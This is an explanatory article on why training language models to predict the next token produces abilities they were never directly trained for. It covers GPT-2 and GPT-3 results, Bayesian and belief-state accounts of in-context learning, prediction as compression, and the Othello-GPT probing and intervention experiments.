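# How training a model to predict text gives it abilities it was never trained for

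## What does it mean to be good at something one was never trained to do?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the network only to predict the next small piece of text, across a very large collection of documents. After this stage, early models could translate, summarise and do sums, although nobody had set them those tasks. Researchers still disagree about why learning to predict text produces such abilities and how far they extend. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "never trained to do it" and "able to do it" can each mean several things.

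### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word takes several. OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

At each position in the text the network puts a probability on every token in the vocabulary. The training procedure then checks which token actually came and computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network had put on that token:

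$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(\text{next token} \mid \text{all tokens before it})$$

With logarithms in base 2, loss is measured in bits. If a network gives the right token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. A network that assigned equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its loss is the sum of their losses. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 give the passage a probability of 1/16 and a loss of 4 bits.

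After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and makes that change. This is usually called self-supervised training, because the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label anything (Vassar College teaching slides, 2025). The loss measures progress directly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best earlier system had a loss of about 6.6 bits per word, and GPT-2 had about 3.1.

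Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or may produce more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Some post-training uses examples of good answers, and some is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. The chatbots that the public uses are post-trained.

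### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. They first removed the pages that were not in English. To test translation, they gave the model a few English sentences paired with French ones, then a new English sentence and an equals sign, and took what the model wrote next as the translation.

When GPT-2 translated French into English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 when translating English into French. These translations are poor, but it was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because a language detector found just 10 megabytes of French in its 40 gigabytes of training text, about a five-hundredth of what researchers normally used. Some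 of that French came from English writers translating a phrase in passing, such as a man who disliked the word "perfume" and thought "parfum" was somewhat better.

To get summaries, the team added "TL;DR:" after a news article. The phrase is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" and often introduces a summary on forums. The results scored 21.4 points on an average of standard overlap scores, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue, the score dropped by 6.4 points, so the cue had triggered some behaviour specific to summarising, even if it was weak.

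Radford and colleagues conjectured that a large enough model would learn to carry out the tasks demonstrated in text, because doing so helps it predict the text. The loss on a translation exercise is the ordinary next-token loss, counted only over the translated words, so a model with the lowest possible loss on everything would also have the lowest possible loss on the exercise. This argument applies only to a model that has reached that minimum. In preliminary experiments, the team found that models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than when they were taught explicitly.

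A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The paper focused on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The prompt typically held 10 to 100 worked examples in the "few-shot" setting, and an instruction but no examples in the "zero-shot" setting.

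With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. When asked to remove stray punctuation from between the letters of a word, it succeeded about 8% of the time with no examples and 67% with a hundred. It could not spell words backwards, with or without examples. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people screeghed at each other for several minutes and then went outside for ice cream.

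Brown and colleagues took the jump from 8% to 67% as a sign that the model learned the task from the prompt, since such puzzles are unlikely to occur in web text. However, they could not confirm that the puzzles were absent from it. The examples may instead only have shown the model which of its existing skills to use. The paper's definition of in-context learning deliberately covers both possibilities.

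### Three meanings of "never trained directly"

GPT-2's ability to translate French is the mildest case of a model doing something it was never trained to do. Its training text included translations and descriptions of translation, but its developers never made translation a goal. Much of what surprises people in language models may be similar, because the web also contains worked physics problems, code reviews and arguments between spouses. The question in these cases is how a model can learn a skill from scattered, unlabelled examples.

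In other cases, the training text contains the parts of a task but not their combination. A clear example uses images instead of text. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small image generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked it for small blue circles. At first it tended to produce something closer to one of the kinds it had seen. With enough further training, it got both the size and the colour right. The researchers had made every training image themselves, so they could be sure that none showed a small blue circle.

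GPT-3's arithmetic is probably another example, though the evidence is less clear. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests calculation more than recall. However, the search covered only two ways of writing a sum and would have missed a column of figures in a table.

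Some domains are absent from the training text altogether. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested models trained on text from before 1931. After seeing examples in the prompt, the models wrote a few correct Python programs, all of them one-liners or slight edits of the examples.

Someone who claims that a model can do engineering "without training" has to say which of these readings they mean before anyone can check the claim. If the training text included practice at the task, the informative experiment is to remove that practice and train again. If the claim is about new combinations, researchers have to search the training data for them, and near-matches are easy to miss. If the claim is about an absent domain, it depends on how well the researchers kept that domain out of the data. Much of the clean evidence therefore comes from small models trained on artificial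 data, where the experimenter knows every item.

### Competence and performance

"Good at" is ambiguous too, because it can refer to what someone knows or to what they do on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction into linguistics, calling the first competence and the second performance. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply the distinction to machines. Park and colleagues explain it with a bilingual person who is using only one of two languages. Someone who overheard an hour of English would have no evidence that the speaker also knew Welsh, but prompting the speaker with a question in Welsh would reveal it.

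Saying that a model "knows" something invites objections, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, offer definitions that avoid the word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can have either without the other, just as a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it by panicking despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models look for success without competence but overlook failure despite competence.

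How researchers test a model can affect how good at grammar it seems. They can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Models often look better when the probabilities are compared directly, because they don't also have to judge the sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This distinction works well for grammar, but it is harder to apply to an ability such as designing a bridge, which takes many steps and has no single pair of sentences to compare.

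The weak spot in the general definition is "ideal conditions", because anyone who believes a competence exists can always blame a failure on conditions that were not quite ideal. Firestone's account of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky shows how to guard against this by removing a specific obstacle and checking whether the failure remains. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised Nim with sign language instead. He still never acquired the grammar of signing, which was much stronger evidence that he lacked the competence than a failure to speak would have been.

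Latent competence is an ability that a model's weights support but its ordinary outputs do not show. Park and colleagues report it in their image generators. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to use an ability it already has, whether by prompting, giving examples, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), or changing the numbers inside the network as it runs. The "TL;DR:" prompt was an example of elicitation. But a strong enough method can also teach the model a new ability. If a model solves a problem only after fine-tuning on ten thousand similar ones, the fine-tuning may have created the ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists distinguishing revealed abilities from learned ones among the field's unsolved problems.

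### World models

One proposed explanation for unplanned abilities is that a network trained on prediction builds a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and rules, and uses it to produce its outputs. In a board game, the state would be the position of the pieces.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turned part of this idea into something testable. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into an image, and a network turns the image first into activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, and then into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function of the activations gives the robot's place on a floor plan. Write $W$ for the room, $\alpha$ for the camera, $f_1$ for the first part of the network, $g$ for the simple function and $\varphi$ for the step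 from room to floor plan. The requirement is then

$$\varphi(W) = g(f_1(\alpha(W)))$$

The function $g$ has to be simple because a complicated enough one could work out the floor plan by itself. Li and colleagues add that the model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can get the floor plan directly from the camera image. The definition does not depend on accuracy. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would say that it had a model of the game.

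Their criteria cover the state of the world but not how actions change it. Other researchers treat actions as central. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on what an agent does, so a network could pass the vacuum-cleaner test without meeting this definition.

### Why the leading models are hard to read as evidence

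Brown and colleagues reported that 60% of GPT-3's training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages of the kind used for GPT-2, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. A bug left some test questions in the data, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Outsiders now usually know far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average fell to 40 points from 58 the year before. The criteria and the list of companies had both changed, which may account for some of the fall. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

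Post-training adds a second difficulty, because the finished chatbot looks the same wherever its abilities came from. When it solves an engineering problem, the ability may come from pretraining, from thousands of similar problems that the company paid people to write, or from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Testing the base model helps less than it used to. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers of leading coding models add a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training, with hundreds of billions of tokens that include records of models working through long tasks with tools. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with the same kind of stage, whose pretraining data already included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes later stages of base training that target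 mathematics, code, reasoning and following instructions. In K2-Horizon's midtraining, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the developers chose the tokens with particular skills in mind, so it is no longer quite true that nobody set those skills as a task.

Outsiders can at least examine Olmo 3's training data, because its developers released it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. For the OLMo and Apertus models, whose training data are known, it can also follow a change from one stage of post-training to the next. All six models have between 4 and 12 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

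## Why would predicting text require a model of what the text is about?

The main argument starts with the causes of text, which often do not appear in the text itself. A doctor's notes depend on the patient's illness, and the record of a chess game depends on where the pieces stood. The best prediction of the next token therefore depends on how probable each possible cause is, given the text so far. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, so it favors changes that improve the network's estimate of those causes.

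A coin example makes this exact. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and writes down a series of flips. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. The reader sees the flips but never the coin. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.729 with the biased coin and 0.125 with the fair one. Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it predicted the evidence, then gives

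$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{three heads}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.729}{0.5 \times 0.729 + 0.5 \times 0.125} \approx 0.85$$

The probability of another head is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. If a tail comes instead, the probability that the coin is the biased one drops to 0.54.

A predictor that ignored the earlier flips would give heads a probability of 0.7 every time, and its loss on the three heads would be 1.54 bits, compared with 1.23 bits for the ideal predictor. If $q$ is the probability that the coin is biased, the ideal prediction for heads is $0.5 + 0.4q$, so anyone could calculate $q$ from the prediction. In that sense a perfect predictor has to track which coin it is, although the answer never appears in the text. Running counts of heads and tails are enough to calculate $q$, so the predictor does not need anything resembling a picture of a coin.

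*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) applies the same reasoning to ordinary text. Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways and in hundreds of languages, but the same facts help to predict what follows. A network can therefore lower its loss by having one internal signal for the bridge, however the text describes it. Researchers found such a signal in Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot from 2024. A sceptic could object that any good predictor will contain quantities that correlate with the things people write about without representing them. One way to answer is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activations to test whether they cause its outputs. When the researchers fixed the signal at ten times its normal maximum, the chatbot described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the signal did affect what it wrote. But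 Claude 3 Sonnet had been through post-training, so this case cannot show what prediction achieves by itself.

### Prediction and compression

The loss on a text is also, almost exactly, the size of the smallest file into which the predictor can compress it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain the link through a method called arithmetic coding. It divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into intervals, one for each possible next token, with widths equal to the predicted probabilities. It keeps the interval for the token that actually came, divides that one in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. The file needs to store only one number from the final interval. Good predictions leave a wide interval, so a few binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. To recover the text, a copy of the predictor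 repeats the divisions, at each step choosing the token whose interval contains the number.

A compressor saves space by exploiting regularities, and many regularities in text come from its subject matter. The theoretical limit is a predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It averages the predictions of every possible computer program, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. For any program $q$ and any text $x$,

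$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

where $S(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor and the program give to the text, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits captures the process behind a text. Solomonoff's predictor will lose at most 1,000 bits more than that program over the whole text, however long it is. Over a million tokens that is a thousandth of a bit per token, so it ends up predicting almost as well as if someone had told it the process at the start. No computer can run this predictor, though, and the bound does not say what gradient descent will find.

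Delétang and colleagues also measured how well real models compress data. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mostly on text, reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for images and audio, reduced them to 58.5% and 30.3%. Small models trained only on Wikipedia compressed images and audio poorly, and one nearly doubled the size of the images. The larger model had evidently learned ways of predicting that work outside text. These percentages exclude the size of the model, which anyone decompressing the files would need. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but including the weights brought the total to about 14 times the original size.

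### In-context learning as inference

The hidden-cause argument also offers an explanation of in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, consider a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Their explanation is that a network learns during pretraining to infer what kind of document it is reading, because a biography and a recipe continue differently. The examples in a prompt then serve as evidence about the kind of document, which Xie and colleagues call its concept:

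$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

As the examples accumulate, the last term concentrates on one concept, and the model answers according to that concept. The model has identified a task it could already do, although it appears to have learned a new one.

One difficulty is that prompts don't read like ordinary documents. Biographies, for example, rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still converge on the best possible answer, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the abrupt transitions between examples remove. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly.

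They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. The networks did better at the task when the prompt contained more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order, and when the prompts came from concepts missing from training. If large models work the same way, examples in a prompt select among tasks the model learned in training and do not teach it new ones. But five concepts are very few, and a model trained on millions of kinds of document may be able to combine them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian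 account to large models.

### Belief states inside a network

Xie and colleagues examined only what their networks predicted. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the inference in the network's activations. They drew partly on a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. They thought this intuition was natural but too vague to test, so they made it precise by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens.

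Someone who knows all the rules of such a process still cannot see which state it is in. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state and revise it after every token. This set of probabilities is called the belief state, a technical term that implies nothing about a mind. Write the belief state as a row of numbers $\eta$. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$ the new belief state is

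$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The coin calculation is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal probabilities. The points for all possible sequences of tokens form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this fractal from the rules of the process alone. They then recorded the 64 activations at the network's last layer for every input. When they used linear regression to find the flat slice through these activations that best matched the belief states, the fractal appeared in it.

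Regression can produce a pattern by accident, so the team ran several checks. They fitted the slice on 20% of the inputs and found the fractal in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during training, as the loss fell.

In this process, as with the coins, the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the network might have been representing only the probabilities. A second process makes it possible to tell which the network represents. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network could discard it without making its next prediction any worse, but it then couldn't predict the third. Distances between points in the activations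 matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for next-token probabilities. The match with belief states appeared only when the team combined the activations of all layers. The network was thus keeping information that mattered only for later tokens, even though training scored it on one token at a time.

Shai and colleagues did not show how the network updates its belief states or whether it uses them to predict. Good prediction also doesn't require this simple linear layout, because someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without it. The processes had only three to five hidden states. In a board game such as Othello, the hidden state is the whole position, and a belief state for ordinary language would need far more numbers than a network has activations.

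### Extensions to larger models and more natural text

Networks may cope with limited space by tracking independent causes separately. Five independent causes with three states each have 243 combinations, and a belief state over all of them needs 242 numbers. Separate belief states need only two numbers per cause, or 10 in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small transformers learn separate belief states, each in its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the others. Ordinary pretrained models seem to separate variables less fully. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), variables that changed independently in the text occupied overlapping directions.

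In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested the idea on text closer to English. He had one language model write ordinary text while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbour. He then trained a new model with 110 million weights on about 100 million tokens of this text. A probe, which is a small predictor trained to read a fact from a model's activations, identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. The match to the ideal belief state was only moderate, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore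 came from recognising the eight directions, and only a little from learning the order in which they followed one another.

The most direct evidence from ordinary language models comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion weights, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The team had designed 30 of these processes for the experiment, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the team replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This result addresses the causal question that Shai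 and colleagues had left open, although part of the effect may come from the next-token probabilities that every belief state contains.

For most of the processes, however, the 9-billion-weight model predicted only about as well as a simple rule that uses just the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found signs that the activations held more information than the final output used. They had also chosen processes that the models could predict well. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) did not select its problems that way, and found that popular language models did worse than simple statistical baselines.

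### How a predictor can exceed the people it learned from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can be harder than writing it, so training on human writing need not limit a model to human ability. He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but predicting the first prime from the product means factoring it, which is much harder. Similarly, a paper's results section may report a laboratory measurement, which the model has to anticipate. Authors also spend hours on passages that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

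Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that this compares a task with a creature, and that people also face tasks no human performs perfectly. Others objected that a network trained to predict need not itself work as a predictor. These objections do not refute the narrower claim that training keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human level. But rewarding a network for factoring products of large primes does not make factoring learnable, and Yudkowsky says GPT models will not manage it.

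Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can play chess better than the people whose games it was trained on. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the moves in human games, leaving out games by players above a certain rating. The models saw only lists of moves and results, not the rules. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

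The explanation is a setting called temperature, which controls how the program chooses a move from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move as often as the model predicts the players would. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position half the time and otherwise make three different mistakes. A perfect model of the group gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake 1/6. The program then plays the best move half the time at a temperature of 1, but almost every time near 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best of its sources. The gains appeared only at low temperatures, where the program in effect takes a majority vote.

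A majority vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If all three players usually fall into the same trap, that mistake is the most probable move, and a low temperature makes the model play it more often. The researchers suspect that this is why the 1500 model failed to improve, since the players in its training data varied less in the moves they chose. They also stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors skill denoising. It distinguishes this from skill selection, in which a model draws on whichever source is best for the question, and skill generalization, in which the model goes beyond what any of its sources could do. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like skill generalization, which the chess result does not demonstrate.

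### What a finite predictor learns

The argument from hidden causes applies to the best possible predictor. A real network has limited size and training, so it may predict better by using heuristics, local rules that give right answers in common cases without representing the whole domain. In the coin example, a predictor that knows only the overall frequency of heads has an average loss of 0.88 bits per flip, while the ideal predictor's loss approaches 0.73 bits once it has seen enough flips to identify the coin. A rule that uses only the last four flips gets 0.81 bits, about half of the possible improvement, without ever identifying the coin. A model trained on planetary orbits likewise predicted them well without recovering the law of gravity.

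Knowledge that is rarely needed does little to lower the average loss. If it saves 5 bits when it is needed, but is needed only once in a million tokens, it lowers the loss by 0.000005 bits per token. Almost any small improvement in predicting common phrases lowers the loss more. Two networks with similar losses can also differ in ability. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer with a loss of 1.33 got 81% of the in-context problems right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 96% right with a loss of 1.35. Beckmann and Queloz expect a single model to contain both heuristics and deeper mechanisms, so the useful question is which of them handles a given task.

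If prediction shapes everything a model does, it should leave traces even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for these traces in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly converted Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but gave a wrong answer when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31.

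GPT-4's errors in decoding ciphers look like inference that gives too much weight to prior expectations. When asked to decode a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is fluent English but has little to do with the coded sentence. An ideal predictor would not make this mistake, because the coded letters determine the answer. A network that decodes the letters unreliably has to fall back on what sentences usually say.

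In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated four of the tasks on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 often did better than earlier models, especially at moving misplaced articles such as "the" back to their proper positions. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

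The models did poorly on rare ciphers partly because of how they were prompted. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that set out a strategy for the task, and they helped most with shifts that are uncommon on the web. This is probably because the prompts explained how to continue from one end of the alphabet to the other, a step the models often got wrong. With a shift of ten places, however, Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably while GPT-4o got worse.

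## What did the Othello experiments show?

A network that predicts a sequence well may be tracking the hidden causes behind it, or it may be relying on many heuristics. The board game Othello became the standard test case for distinguishing the two because the hidden cause is the position on the board, which a short program can calculate exactly from the list of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

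A disc can change colour many times, so you cannot tell whose it is now just from who placed it. Whether a move is legal can depend on a disc seven squares away.

### A network trained only on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on game transcripts. It had 8 layers and about 25 million weights. Each transcript was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and the vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network started from random weights, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 lies next to B4, that there are two players or that discs change colour.

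The main version of the model learned from 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. These games contain no strategy, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero probability. A second version learned from about 140,000 championship games.

In games it had not seen, the main version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, but the error rate on the test games was still 0.02%. Memorised games therefore cannot explain the result. The network could still be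 using local rules, because a rule about a few neighbouring squares works equally well after an unfamiliar opening.

Checking only whether the network's most probable move is legal is also a lenient test. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves. The total was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58.

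### Reading the board with a probe

After each move, every layer of the network produces 512 activations. A linear probe calculates the state of one square from them:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer (black, white or empty). Multiplying $W$ by $x$ gives each answer a score, a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Without changing Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square on positions whose true boards they had calculated, and tested it on other positions.

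They also tried nonlinear probes, which pass the activations through a small network of their own before giving an answer. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so a probe can beat guesswork on a network that has learned nothing. For this reason the team trained the same probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
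|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Nonlinear probes recovered almost the whole board, but only from trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way".

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why she was not impressed at first. A nonlinear probe is itself a network trained to predict the board. If the activations held only a compressed list of the moves, a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them, even though the model had not. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this objection, because a nonlinear probe gained almost nothing on that network. But training might have put the moves into a form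 that is easier for a probe to use, without producing a representation of the board.

### Changing the encoded board

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore carried out an intervention. Suppose that a game has reached a position with a white disc on E6. The researchers ran the network on the moves as far as its fourth layer, where the probe read E6 as white. They then adjusted the activations, leaving the weights alone, until the probe read E6 as black and the other squares as before. Each adjustment was a step of gradient descent:

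$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

The network then continued its calculation from the altered activations. Part of the change disappeared in the next layer, because a transformer also draws on the activations from earlier moves, which still matched the original board. So the researchers repeated the change after each remaining layer, then looked at the predicted moves.

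The input list of moves stayed the same. If Othello-GPT made its predictions directly from that list, without using the encoded board, it would still predict moves that were legal on the original board. The team counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. If the altered board had eight legal moves and the network's top eight contained seven of them, that would count as two errors.

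Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the intervention and 2.68 without it. A second set of 1,000 positions used altered boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The training games could not have contained these boards, so the network must have worked out the legal moves from the encoded position rather than recalling stored ones.

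The team also used the method to find which squares mattered for a prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about how experts choose moves.

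### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the same network represents the board linearly. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This change of labels raised the probes' accuracy from at most 75% to 99.6%.

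The difference arises because the players alternate. A disc that stays black is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next. To read its colour from activations that encode ownership, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. The disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. This amounts to checking whether two bits differ, which no weighted sum can do. A nonlinear probe can, which explains why only nonlinear probes had worked with the original labels. Ownership is more convenient than colour for predicting moves, since the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, used information only from one player's moves.

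With the right labels, the intervention became much simpler. To change a disc's owner, the team added the probe's direction for "mine", a fixed list of numbers, to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the original method. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the encoded board and left an average of 0.02 errors.

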